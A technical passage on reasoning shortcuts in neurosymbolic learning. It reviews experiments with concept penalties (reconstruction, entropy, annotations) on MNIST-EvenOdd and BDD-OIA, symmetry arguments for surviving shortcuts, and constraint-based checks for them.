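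On the six-concept version of BDD-OIA, the soft prior reached a concept F1 of 0.362, compared with 0.330 for the best baselines and 0.456 for full annotation. Soft axioms have an advantage when the ontology contains mistakes, because a single wrong hard axiom can exclude a combination that occurs in the data, whereas a wrong soft axiom only makes it less likely. But when Song and Hoehndorf deliberately added an axiom that favoured a shortcut, structured decoding shifted towards that shortcut.

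### Concept labels without human annotators

A program can also produce the concept labels. In abductive learning, which Yang and colleagues analysed in 2024, a reasoner finds the concept combinations that would explain the task label. It typically selects the combination closest to the network's current prediction, and the network then trains on it as if a person had annotated it. These pseudo-labels require only computation and always comply with the rules.

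Pseudo-labels can also reinforce the network's mistakes. Suppose a stop scene contains only a pedestrian, but the network gives "red light only" the highest probability. That combination explains the label, so the reasoner selects it and training raises its probability further. If a deterministic mapping fits the labels, its pseudo-labels are its own predictions and its loss is 0. In task B, this form of supervision therefore excludes none of the 65,536 mappings (arithmetic). Soft grounding also uses the network's own predictions to choose among valid combinations, and its poor digit accuracy shows the same weakness in practice. A few annotated images or prototypes can address this by making the right combination the most probable at the start of training.

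Foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad collections of data, are another source of concept labels. A model trained on images and text can answer questions such as "Is there a pedestrian in this picture?" for every training image. Its answers don't depend on the predictor being trained, so they can avoid the circularity and give each concept its ordinary name. However, the cross-entropy loss treats wrong answers the same way as right ones. If 10% of the answers about pedestrians are wrong at random, the best extractor gives the true value a probability of 0.9, and its most probable reading is still correct. If the model consistently misses pedestrians at night, the extractor learns to miss them too. If the traffic lights are also unlabelled, the label "stop" then pushes the extractor to report a red light instead, so the foundation model's labels create a shortcut.

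Human annotations can have the same fault. Marconato and colleagues found that many BDD-OIA annotations mark the concepts needed for a left turn as absent when the correct action includes turning left. Every version of DeepProbLog they trained also predicted those concepts as absent. A developer can use the rules to find some of these errors, because an annotation of "no pedestrian, no red light" contradicts the label "stop". This check misses any error that leaves the label unchanged, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a red light.

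## What happened when the penalties were tested?

The main evidence on these penalties comes from an experiment that Marconato and colleagues published in 2023. They tested reconstruction, per-concept entropy and annotated concepts, alone and in every combination, on an arithmetic task with three systems. No single penalty produced the right digits. Combining all three produced them in DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, but no penalty or combination did with the semantic loss. They then tried entropy and annotations on real driving scenes.

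### Sums of even or odd digits

The arithmetic task was MNIST-EvenOdd. Its images show four pairs of even digits (0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8) and four pairs of odd digits (1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9), each in both orders. The training set covers 16 of the 100 possible ordered pairs, and the label is always 6, 10 or 12. Every extractor was disentangled, using one classifier to read each digit separately. The concept annotations covered only the digits 4 and 9.

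Marconato and colleagues trained ten models on 6,720 images for each combination of system and penalties, then computed F1 scores on 960 test images. They treat a concept F1 below about 95% as a sign of a shortcut. The table gives the average scores in per cent, with standard deviations for the concept scores.

| Penalties | DeepProbLog: labels | DeepProbLog: concepts | Semantic loss: labels | Semantic loss: concepts | Logic Tensor Networks: labels | Logic Tensor Networks: concepts |
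|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.1 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 98.1 | 0.3 ± 0.1 |
| reconstruction | 79.8 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 76.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| entropy | 98.1 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 99.4 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 81.9 | 53.9 ± 0.7 |
| annotations | 84.9 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 99.3 | 21.5 ± 6.2 | 98.1 | 0.2 ± 0.1 |
| reconstruction and entropy | 75.4 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 99.6 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 97.9 | 38.1 ± 16.7 |
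| reconstruction and annotations | 84.0 | 1.9 ± 4.4 | 99.3 | 61.5 ± 7.8 | 98.1 | 0.2 ± 0.1 |
| entropy and annotations | 91.9 | 88.0 ± 6.3 | 99.4 | 41.5 ± 8.2 | 98.2 | 98.6 ± 0.1 |
| all three | 95.4 | 96.2 ± 0.2 | 99.5 | 47.2 ± 9.8 | 98.1 | 98.5 ± 0.2 |

Only three of the 24 results pass the 95% mark, and all three come from runs that used both entropy and annotations. Adding reconstruction to that combination made no difference to Logic Tensor Networks, but in DeepProbLog it raised concept F1 from 88.0 to 96.2 and made the runs much more consistent.

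### Ten digits read as three

For the runs with the best label F1, Marconato and colleagues also published confusion matrices, which show how often each true digit received each prediction. Without penalties, DeepProbLog and the Logic Tensor Network predicted only three of the ten digits. Only two of the 36 mappings that fit the labels use so few (arithmetic). One maps 0, 1, 5 and 6 to 3, maps 2, 3, 7 and 8 to 5, and maps 4 and 9 to 7. The other uses only 2, 4 and 6. Both get every sum right but every digit wrong, so a model that learns either one has perfect labels and a concept F1 of 0.

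A perfect reconstruction penalty would exclude both mappings. Under the first, for example, the images 0 + 6 and 1 + 5 are both predicted as (3, 3), so the decoder cannot reconstruct both images from the concepts. By calculation, only four of the 36 mappings would remain with a decoder for the whole image, as in this experiment. Yet DeepProbLog still used only three digits with both the reconstruction and entropy penalties.

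The style variables may explain this failure. The decoder receives 40 numbers, 20 of which represent two digits with ten possible values each. The other 20 presumably describe style, but they have ample room to encode which digits the image contains as well. Reconstruction also lowered label F1, from 85.1 to 79.8 in DeepProbLog and from 98.1 to 76.3 in Logic Tensor Networks. Marconato and colleagues conclude that reconstruction interfered with the ordinary training objective in both systems.

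Entropy should work well on this task, because the training data use all ten digits almost equally. The penalty is 0.02 for the intended mapping and 0.53 for the first three-digit mapping (arithmetic). However, one shortcut has the same penalty as the intended mapping:

| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted digit | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

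This mapping swaps the even and odd digits. It gets every sum right and every digit wrong, which matches the scores of DeepProbLog with entropy alone (98.1 for labels and 0.1 for concepts). Other shortcuts could produce the same averages, so the scores do not show that the runs learned this one.

In Logic Tensor Networks, the entropy penalty alone raised concept F1 to 53.9 but lowered label F1 from 98.1 to 81.9. The confusion matrix shows many correct digits and several wrong ones. These models fit the labels less well than the same system without the penalty, so their remaining errors are not reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense.

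Adding reconstruction brought the label score back up to 97.9, but concept F1 fell to 38.1. In the run with the highest label score, the model identified only the odd digits correctly. One mapping of this kind reads 0 as 4, 2 as 6, 4 as 8, 6 as 2 and 8 as 4. It passes the test for whole-image reconstruction, and its entropy penalty works out to only 0.07, so neither penalty does much to move training away from it.

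### Why combinations do better

Combining penalties can exclude more mappings than any one of them alone. In task A (3 + 2 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9), 60 mappings fit the labels. A decoder for single digits alone leaves 36 of them, and annotating the digit 4 alone leaves six. Using both leaves only the intended mapping and the one that swaps 2 and 3, because the decoder excludes the other four, which read 2 or 3 as a 4 or a 5 (arithmetic).

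The two penalties complement each other because they exclude different errors. Annotating 4 stops the classifier from swapping 4 and 5, which reconstruction alone would allow. The classifier could still read both 2 and 4 as 4, but reconstruction prevents that. The choice of digit also matters, since annotating 2 instead of 4 would leave ten mappings, or six with reconstruction (arithmetic).

Counting alone does not explain the results on MNIST-EvenOdd. Annotating 4 and 9 leaves only the intended mapping, and Marconato and colleagues expected this to be enough in principle. But DeepProbLog with annotations alone had a concept F1 of 0.1 and misread even the 4s and 9s. Its label F1 of 84.9 was also poor, so training had not reached the optimum that the count describes.

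The entropy penalty probably helps training get closer to that optimum. A classifier that uses only three labels for all ten digits has a high entropy penalty, which encourages it to use the other seven. Once it uses all ten, the two mappings with the lowest penalty are the intended one and one that swaps even and odd digits. A single annotated digit can decide between them. This would explain why annotations failed alone but succeeded with the entropy penalty, although the experiment did not track the concepts during training to check this.

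Even this pair of penalties was unreliable in DeepProbLog. Some runs recovered every digit, but the run with the best label F1 still misread the 7s. Since 7 occurs only in 3 + 7, misreading that digit alone makes the sum wrong, so this run had not fully fitted the labels either.

### The exception: the semantic loss

The semantic loss gave the best label predictions, but in most combinations with annotations its concept predictions were much worse than the best results from Logic Tensor Networks or DeepProbLog. Marconato and colleagues attribute both results to how it predicts labels. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks derive the label by applying the rules to the concepts. With the semantic loss, a small neural network with 50 hidden units computes the label from the extractor's raw scores for the two digits.

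This network can learn the right sums even if it gets the digits wrong, because the raw scores can still distinguish the images. A penalty can therefore disturb the concepts without making the labels less accurate. Correct labels also constrain the concepts less, because the rules influence training only through the semantic loss.

With annotations alone, the confusion matrix shows that the model recognised only 4s and 9s correctly. Getting two digits out of ten right would give a score of roughly 20, close to the measured 21.5. If the predicted concepts had also satisfied the rules, the correct 4s and 9s would have determined all the other digits. The semantic loss therefore cannot have been at its minimum in that run, and a higher weight on it might have helped. A higher weight would not help against a genuine shortcut, because the semantic loss is already zero there.

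More penalties did not always improve the concepts in this system. Reconstruction and annotations together scored 61.5, the highest for the semantic loss, but adding the entropy penalty reduced the score to 47.2. With ten runs of each combination, the difference is about 3.6 standard errors (our calculation), so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Choosing the weights without seeing the concepts

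Each penalty needs a weight relative to the label loss. Marconato and colleagues tried six weights from 0.1 to 10, together with different learning rates. They looked first for the best label F1 on a validation set of 1,920 images, then for the lowest penalty on the same set. For combinations of penalties, they kept the individual weights and tuned only the overall strength.

Neither step uses concept F1, which is realistic because someone who needs an unsupervised penalty usually has no concept annotations to compute it with. But the procedure cannot distinguish the intended mapping from one that swaps even and odd digits, because both give the same labels and entropy penalty and both allow perfect reconstruction.

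Tuning on labels can also select a weight too small to correct the concepts. Annotations interfered with the training of Logic Tensor Networks, so Marconato and colleagues reduced the annotation weight to 0.01, a tenth of the smallest value in the original search. At this weight, concept F1 was 0.2 both for annotations alone and for annotations with reconstruction. Such a weak penalty had no effect, but these results don't rule out that a stronger one would have worked. A stronger penalty might also have reduced label accuracy somewhat.

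A small annotated validation set would let a developer choose penalty weights by concept F1. The scores in the table come from tuning without one, so they do not show the best concepts that each penalty could achieve. Combined penalties are harder still to tune, and Marconato and colleagues warn in the 2026 overview that combining them can produce complicated loss functions that are difficult to optimise. Smoothing also conflicts with annotations, as it does with reconstruction, because training on annotations rewards confident predictions.

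### Driving scenes

For the BDD-OIA dashcam images, Marconato and colleagues used only DeepProbLog because it is the only one of the three systems that guarantees compliance with the traffic rules. Pretrained networks, including an object detector, turned each frame into 2,048 numbers. The extractor then predicted all 21 concepts together from these numbers. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

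| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, labels only | 71.4 ± 0.1 | 39.4 ± 6.2 |
| DeepProbLog with entropy | 72.1 ± 0.1 | 48.1 ± 0.3 |
| DeepProbLog with annotations | 68.2 ± 0.2 | 60.5 ± 0.1 |
| DeepProbLog with both | 68.3 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 0.1 |
| Extractor trained only on annotations, then frozen | 64.8 ± 0.2 | 60.3 ± 0.1 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 ± 0.1 | 62.1 ± 0.1 |

CBM-AUC is an earlier model that learns from annotated concepts, adds its own concepts and predicts the labels with a linear layer instead of rules. The frozen extractor shows how well the concepts can be learned without interference from the label loss. The extractor reached only 60.3 even though every training frame had annotations, so the 95% mark from the digit task is not a useful benchmark here. The images are harder than the digits, and the annotations contain errors.

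The entropy penalty closed about two fifths of the gap between label-only training and training with annotations (arithmetic). It also made results far more consistent across runs and slightly improved label predictions. But the confusion matrices still show collapse, because for some actions the model mapped every true combination of concepts to a single predicted one. Annotations brought the predictions much closer to the true combinations, and adding the entropy penalty to them gained another 1.2 points.

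The annotations lowered label F1 from 71.4 to 68.2. Adding the label loss still raised label F1 by 3.4 points over the frozen extractor, which used annotations alone, and the concepts were no worse.

### Why annotations failed for left turns

Annotations did not prevent collapse for left turns. The rules allow a left turn if at least one of three permitting concepts is present (a left-turn lane, a green light for turning left, or traffic to follow to the left) and none of three blocking concepts is. Marconato and colleagues attribute the collapse to the annotation errors described earlier, which mark the permitting concepts as absent in frames whose label allows the turn. The counts in the paper's list of annotations add up to 1,404 positive marks for the three permitting concepts on the left and 12,264 for those on the right.

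In such a frame, no prediction can satisfy both the label and the annotations. Let q be the probability that the extractor gives to at least one permitting concept being present, and suppose that it is certain that nothing blocks the turn. The relevant part of the loss is then

$$-\log q - \lambda \log(1-q)$$

The first term comes from the label and the second from the three annotations, with weight λ. The minimum is at q = 1/(1 + λ). Marconato and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 1 and 5. Substituting these into the formula gives q = 0.91, 0.5 and 0.17. A high weight therefore leads the model to predict that a left turn is not allowed when the label allows it. A low weight reduces the influence of the correct annotations as well as the incorrect ones.

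The models predicted these concepts as absent. Since DeepProbLog must follow its rules, it has no basis for predicting a left turn. This conflict may also account for part of the loss in label F1. The formal guarantee that annotations remove only shortcuts requires correct annotations, so it does not apply to these frames.

### Later results

Bortolotti and colleagues repeated the label-only part of the digit experiment in 2024, with ten runs per system. On a scale from 0 to 1, concept F1 on MNIST-EvenOdd was 0.06 for DeepProbLog and 0.05 for Logic Tensor Networks. The researchers also measured collapse, the share of concept values that the model never predicts. Logic Tensor Networks scored 0.70 ± 0.01, which means they predicted only three of the ten digits, as in the 2023 confusion matrix. DeepProbLog scored 0.61, which means it predicted about four.

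These results confirm the failure without penalties. Bortolotti and colleagues trained both systems on labels alone in their main comparison, so that comparison does not test whether the penalties work. The label scores were less consistent with the earlier ones. Label F1 was 0.66 for Logic Tensor Networks, compared with 0.98 earlier, and 0.94 for DeepProbLog, compared with 0.85. Label performance on this task evidently depends on implementation and tuning, so small differences between penalties in the 2023 table deserve little weight.

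The comparison also included a concept-bottleneck model, a network that predicts concepts and then computes the label from them with a learned linear layer. Bortolotti and colleagues gave it 100 annotated examples of the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9. Its concept F1 was 0.44, about what a model would score if it learned these four digits and little else. The model trained with the semantic loss showed the same pattern with two annotated digits. Both systems predict the label with a learned layer, so learning to read some digits correctly does not necessarily help them learn the others through the rules.

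Logic Tensor Networks had a concept F1 of only 0.35 on Kand-Logic, the task with coloured shapes, but a collapse score of 0.00. Penalties against collapse may therefore have little to correct here. This evidence is limited because the score counts a value as used even if the model predicts it only once.

Bortolotti and colleagues also created SDD-OIA, a synthetic version of the driving task that lets researchers change the traffic rules after training. DeepProbLog, trained on labels alone, had a label F1 of 0.80 under the original rules and 0.62 under the rules for an emergency vehicle. The label F1 of Logic Tensor Networks fell from 0.82 to 0.72. BDD-OIA has no such test, so its results do not show how much the gains in concept F1 from the entropy penalty and annotations would help under new rules.

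The summary table in the 2026 overview is only partly consistent with these experiments. Marconato and colleagues give reconstruction a tick, meaning that it prevents all shortcuts, for the family of tasks based on MNIST-Addition. MNIST-EvenOdd belongs to that family, but reconstruction alone never achieved a concept F1 above 0.1% on it. They also write in the overview that reconstruction cannot exclude every shortcut, and give a one-to-one relabelling of digits as an example. The tick is justified only for tasks in which every shortcut merges digits that the decoder must distinguish.

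The overview also gives concept supervision a tick for these tasks. The tick is correct if the annotations are sufficiently complete and the model learns to fit them, but not for the 2023 experiment, which annotated two digits. Entropy has a question mark, meaning "not evaluated", although the 2023 paper tested the penalty's per-concept version on MNIST-EvenOdd. For BDD-OIA, the overview marks both entropy and concept supervision as failing to prevent all shortcuts, which matches the measured results.

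## When does a shortcut survive every penalty?

On MNIST-EvenOdd, the shortcut that swaps even and odd digits has the same entropy penalty as the intended mapping. Such ties occur in many tasks and hold whatever the penalty's weight.

### The invariance argument

Let π be a relabelling, a one-to-one function that replaces each combination of concepts with another. Suppose that it never changes the label, so β_K(π(c)) = β_K(c) for every combination c. In the driving task, swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" has this property. From any extractor p, construct a relabelled extractor q that gives π(c) the probability that p gave to c. Its label probabilities are

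$$q(y \mid x; K) = \sum_{c\,:\,\beta_K(\pi(c)) = y} p(c \mid x) = \sum_{c\,:\,\beta_K(c) = y} p(c \mid x) = p(y \mid x; K)$$

The two extractors therefore have the same label loss. If the penalty P is also the same for both, then

$$-\mathcal{L}(q) + \lambda P(q) = -\mathcal{L}(p) + \lambda P(p) \quad \text{for every } \lambda$$

If p is the correct extractor, q is a shortcut with the same total loss. Increasing λ or adding more penalties with this property changes both losses by the same amount. When p is correct, π only needs to preserve the labels of combinations in the training data. The swap of even and odd digits meets this weaker condition, although it gives wrong results for other sums, such as 0 + 0.

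Reconstruction meets the condition if the decoder is flexible enough to undo the relabelling, for example by learning to draw a person for "red light". A decoder fixed in advance to draw a lamp for "red light" could not do this, but somebody would have had to teach it what "red light" means.

A contrastive loss compares the extractor's outputs with one another. If these outputs are probabilities of whole combinations, relabelling reorders every output in the same way and leaves their similarities unchanged. The joint entropy is also unchanged, because it does not depend on which combination has which probability. Relabelling does not affect the smoothing penalty either, because smoothing treats all combinations alike.

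A loss computed concept by concept does not change if π renames the values of each concept separately or swaps two concepts of the same kind. It can change if π mixes concepts, such as by swapping only 000 and 011 in the parity task, and some patterns are more common than others. But the change can favour either mapping, as in the earlier example of unevenly distributed driving scenes.

Concept supervision does not meet the condition. If an image x is annotated with its true concepts g, the relabelled extractor's loss is −log p(π⁻¹(g) | x), which is infinite if p assigns g probability 1 and π changes g. Only relabellings that leave every annotated value unchanged avoid this penalty. Prototypes depend on concept names in the same way.

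### Three bits with separate networks

The parity task shows the argument at its simplest. Suppose each of the three bits has its own network, which can copy the bit, flip it, always predict 0 or always predict 1. This gives 4³ = 64 deterministic mappings. A constant network cannot fit the labels, because changing its true bit changes the parity but none of the predictions. Flipping one or three bits reverses the parity. Four mappings remain:

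| Mapping | 011 (even) becomes | 001 (odd) becomes | Unsupervised penalties | Fits an annotation of the first bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy all bits | 011 | 001 | equal | yes |
| Flip bits 1 and 2 | 101 | 111 | equal | no |
| Flip bits 1 and 3 | 110 | 100 | equal | no |
| Flip bits 2 and 3 | 000 | 010 | equal | yes |

As noted earlier, a decoder can undo these flips. Two patterns that differ in one bit before the flips still differ in one bit afterwards, so a contrastive loss does not change. If a bit is 1 in 90% of the inputs, its flipped version is 1 in 10%, and the entropy is the same. Smoothing treats a prediction of 0.9 for 1 and 0.1 for 0 the same as the reverse. Therefore, these penalties, alone or together, exclude none of the three shortcuts, even when the bits are unevenly distributed.

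With m bits, 2^(m−1) mappings fit the labels, so ten bits have 511 shortcuts, and excluding all of them takes nine annotated bits (arithmetic).

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, describe such relabellings as a symmetry group, in which each relabelling can be undone and applying two in succession gives another. Here, flipping bits 1 and 2 and then bits 2 and 3 is the same as flipping bits 1 and 3. A combination's orbit is the set of combinations that the group can reach from it. The orbit of 011 contains all four even patterns, so the labels and these penalties cannot distinguish one even pattern from another. They also prove that averaging an extractor's predictions over the whole group leaves its label probabilities unchanged. Their group excludes collapses, which cannot be undone and which reconstruction and contrastive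 penalties act against.

### Testing whether the rules fix the names

A developer can check for surviving relabellings before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* treats this check as a constraint satisfaction problem, which means choosing unknowns to satisfy a set of conditions. The unknowns are the names given to the true values, such as the ten handwritten digits, and the conditions come from the rules and labels. Each true value has the same name wherever it appears, as with a shared digit classifier. The paper's main results also assume that no two values share a name, so they describe the relabellings that remain when a penalty fully prevents collapse.

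Eight one-to-one namings of the digits 0 to 3 satisfy the two training sums 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. Seven of them are shortcuts, including the one that swaps 1 and 2. The paper proves that a task can be free of shortcuts only if no swap of two names turns one valid naming into another. This is because, if only one naming is valid, swapping two of its names produces a different naming, which must be invalid.

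A task can pass this test and still have shortcuts. The paper's counterexample has three values with the intended names 0, 1 and 2. The second name must be one more than the first, and the third one more than the second, where 2 plus 1 counts as 0. The namings (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all meet these conditions, but swapping any two names in any of them breaks a condition. Changing one valid naming into another means changing all three names at once.

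The same gap appears in MNIST-EvenOdd, where the only one-to-one shortcut swaps even and odd digits. It exchanges five pairs of names at once (0 with 5, 1 with 6, and so on), so checking one swap at a time does not find it (arithmetic).

Linking the conditions does not guarantee a unique naming either. In the example with two sums, 0 and 3 appear in one condition and 1 and 2 in another, so some rearrangements within one pair leave the other unchanged. In the counterexample, the conditions connect all three values, yet two shortcuts remain. The paper leaves open which general conditions would be sufficient.

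Its verification procedure therefore searches for alternative namings directly, using answer set programming, in which a solver lists the solutions to a set of logical rules. The program first checks that the intended naming satisfies every condition, then excludes it and looks for another. Finding one proves that a shortcut exists, while an exhaustive search that finds none proves that the intended naming is unique among those allowed.

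Deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, so the search can be hard in the worst case. A single alternative naming proves that a shortcut exists and is quick to check, but no short proof of absence is known that works for every task. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. The paper proves both results by translating a formula into a naming problem with exactly one shortcut for each solution.

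On eight tasks based on rsbench, the program took about half a second or less per task, with a limit of 10,000 namings. The last column of the table shows how many names a greedy repair procedure had to fix to remove all shortcuts, including collapses. Fixing a name has the same effect as a perfect annotation of that value.

| Task | Values to name | Shortcuts, collapses allowed | Shortcuts, one-to-one only | Names fixed by greedy repair |
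|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |

MNIST-EvenOdd has 35 shortcuts, which confirms the corrected count given earlier. Ruling out collapse solves only two of the eight tasks. One is MNIST-Half, which has the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. It has two shortcuts, and both read 0 and 1 correctly. One reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, and the other reads them as 4, 1 and 2. Each gives two digits the same label, so a perfect penalty against collapse on single digits would rule out both.

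The results for the four larger tasks are weaker evidence about real training sets because the paper represented each task with only two to eight synthetic examples and reduced Kandinsky from 18 concepts to eight. More training examples would add conditions and could remove many of the shortcuts. The two repair failures are hard to explain. The printed algorithm fixes a new name at every step, so it should finish SDD-OIA in at most 21 steps and CLE4EVR in at most eight, but the paper reports no success within 100.

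### When a unique solution makes a task learnable

In *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, He and Li (2025) reach a similar condition from learning theory. They call a task learnable if, with enough labelled examples, minimising the label error makes the concept error as small as desired with high probability. Their main theorem assumes that two images get the same prediction exactly when they have the same true concept. Under this assumption, the extractor has already sorted the images into the right clusters and only has to name them. Each training example constrains the names, and the task is learnable if exactly one naming satisfies all the constraints.

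Addition with a shared digit classifier shows how the names can follow from one another. The sum 0 + 0 = 0 forces the cluster of 0s to have the name 0, and 0 + 1 = 1 then fixes the name of the 1s. When the solution is unique, the number of examples N needed for a concept error of at most ε satisfies

$$N > \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal{B}|}{\epsilon}$$

where |B| is a constant of the task and κ depends on how the data are distributed. Halving the error therefore takes only (log 2)/κ more examples.

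For tasks with several solutions, He and Li count the clusters whose name differs between solutions. If d of the L clusters differ, the expected concept error is at most d/L as the data grow. Suppose we remove the sum 2 + 4 = 6 from MNIST-Half. The classifier can then swap 2 and 3, so d/L is 2/5 and the concept error is at most 40%. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the names of all ten digits differ between solutions, so the bound is a trivial 100% (arithmetic).

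Reconstruction and contrastive penalties on single digits are meant to produce roughly the clusters that this assumption describes. He and Li suggest pretraining and self-supervised learning to encourage such clusters. They also prove that, if the extractor is unrestricted, every task in which some label fits two or more combinations of concepts has an extractor that minimises the label error but not the concept error.

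Their assumption requires different clusters to have different names, but the constraint problem as written does not state this. In MNIST-Half, one naming is valid with this requirement and three are valid without it.

### How large the concept loss can be

Yang and colleagues' theorem, mentioned earlier, concerns the size of the error. They measure how much the rules reveal about the concepts by the knowledge complexity, which Marconato and colleagues restate in the 2026 overview as

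$$\mathrm{KC} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\#\{c : (c, y)\ \text{violates}\ K\}\Big]$$

The complexity, written D_KB in the smoothing bound, is the average number of combinations that a label rules out. With |C| combinations in total, its maximum is |C| − 1, reached when every label leaves exactly one combination. In the driving task, "stop" rules out one of the four combinations and "go" rules out three, so if half of the scenes are labelled "stop", the complexity is 2 and the maximum is 3 (arithmetic). In the parity task, the complexity is 4 and the maximum is 7.

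The theorem applies to an unrestricted extractor whenever the complexity is below the maximum. If a scene contains only a pedestrian, and the extractor gives "pedestrian only" probability ε and "red light only" probability 1 − ε, the label "stop" still has probability 1. But the concept loss is −log ε, which is 4.6 for ε = 0.01, 13.8 for ε = 0.000001, and grows without bound as ε approaches 0.

A penalty that stays the same when concepts are relabelled cannot restore a bound on the concept loss. An extractor that always swaps pedestrians and red lights has the same label loss and penalties as the correct extractor, but its concept loss is infinite in every scene that contains only one of the two. Giving every combination of concepts a minimum probability, as in the smoothing theorem, keeps the concept loss finite but does not make the true combination the most probable.

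The theorem reveals little about how often the concepts are wrong. An extractor that is right on 99.9% of images has an infinite expected loss if it assigns the true concepts a probability of 0 on the rest. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee based on the label loss, but it does not show what a typical training run will learn. He and Li's d/L is more informative about how often errors occur because it bounds the share of wrong predictions.

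### Shortcuts that are not relabellings

Even if only the intended deterministic mapping remains, an extractor may still split its probability between right and wrong combinations. The extremality condition, mentioned earlier, excludes this under the assumptions behind the counting formula. Let β(·)_y be the probability that the reasoning layer gives the label y. For any two combinations c and c′ whose most probable labels differ, and any w between 0 and 1, the condition is

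$$\max_y \beta\big(w\,c + (1-w)\,c'\big)_y < \max\Big(\max_y \beta(c)_y,\; \max_y \beta(c')_y\Big)$$

Here w c + (1 − w) c′ stands for a prediction that gives c probability w and c′ probability 1 − w. DeepProbLog satisfies the condition. If it splits its probability equally between the digit pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2), the sums 1 and 2 each get 0.5, whereas putting all the probability on one pair would give that pair's sum a probability of 1. According to Marconato and colleagues, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks with suitable fuzzy operators also satisfy the condition.

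A reasoning layer that uses only the most probable combination violates the condition. Under the rule y = 2c₁ + c₂, which has no deterministic shortcuts, an extractor could give the true combination a probability of 0.6 and another combination 0.4. The layer would still give the right label a probability of 1, so the label loss would be 0 and would not correct the extractor's probabilities. A reconstruction penalty would push the extractor towards certainty, whereas smoothing would favour the split.

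A shortcut can also survive on combinations outside the support, because the label loss and all the penalties are averages over training images. Suppose the training scenes never show a red light and a pedestrian together. An extractor can be right on every training image and still report only a red light when both appear, which would send the ambulance through a crossing with someone on it.

Even complete annotation of the training set does not rule out shortcuts here. The MNIST-EvenOdd training set omits 84 of the 100 digit pairs, and an extractor that reads both digits together could map each omitted pair to any of 100 predictions, so 100⁸⁴ mappings agree with every training label and annotation. Marconato and colleagues point out that guarantees from learning theory do not cover this case, because they apply only to data distributed like the training set.

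Finally, training may stop before it reaches any optimum. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks on MNIST-AddMul with sums only. Both systems had a concept F1 of 0.0%, and their label F1 scores were only 68.1% and 67.4%, respectively. Neither had consistently learned the sums, so a shortcut alone does not explain their errors. Counting admissible mappings cannot predict such failures.

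### Can training break the tie?

Training may reach some solutions more often than others even when their losses are equal. One could argue that neural networks tend to learn simple functions, and that the intended mapping is often the simplest because it treats similar images alike.

The 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues give this reply some support. They trained unrestricted extractors on MNIST-Addition with all 100 digit pairs and kept only models that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Of these models, 96.7% learned a shortcut with DeepProbLog, 82.9% with the semantic loss and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks. About 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ mappings fit the labels, so a uniformly random choice would practically never find the intended one. Training therefore favours the intended mapping to some extent, but most models still learned a shortcut.

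No such preference can separate two mappings when the relabelling is an exact symmetry of the rules and only reorders the network's output units. Networks normally draw the initial weights for every output unit from the same random distribution, so a starting point and its reordered copy are equally likely. If the loss and penalties are the same for both, gradient descent makes the same updates to each, apart from the order of the units. The intended and relabelled solutions are therefore equally simple, and training is equally likely to reach either.

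In the parity task with a separate network for each bit, a successful run therefore has a three-in-four chance of learning a shortcut. In MNIST-Addition, an extractor that processes both digits together can also output them in the wrong order. If its two sets of outputs start from the same distribution, at most half of the successful runs can learn the intended mapping (arithmetic).

When a relabelling preserves only the labels that occur in training, as in MNIST-EvenOdd, the paths of gradient descent can differ and one solution may have an advantage. But the simpler solution is not always the intended one. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the three-digit readings described earlier use the fewest digits that can fit the labels. On MNIST-AddMul with sums, the intended mapping uses four digits and the only shortcut uses three. A network trained on that task with the semantic loss reached a label F1 of 99.5%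 but a concept F1 of 0.0%. It computes its labels separately from its concepts, so the concepts need not follow the shortcut exactly, but the result gives no evidence that training favoured the intended digits.

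## What helps where the penalties fail?

A penalty cannot exclude a shortcut that has the same total loss as the intended mapping. Changing the extractor's architecture, the training examples, the rules or the set of labels can still reduce the number of mappings that fit. If none of these can be changed, the model's output can at least show that several readings of an image fit its label.

### Reading each concept separately

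In a disentangled extractor, each predicted concept depends only on its own ground-truth concept:

$$p_\theta(C \mid G) = \prod_{j} p_\theta(C_j \mid G_j)$$

This restriction greatly reduces the number of candidate mappings. In the earlier count, only the intended mapping fits the parity task if a single function reads all three bits. This depends on the number of bits being odd. With two bits, flipping both leaves the parity unchanged, so the shared function has one shortcut.

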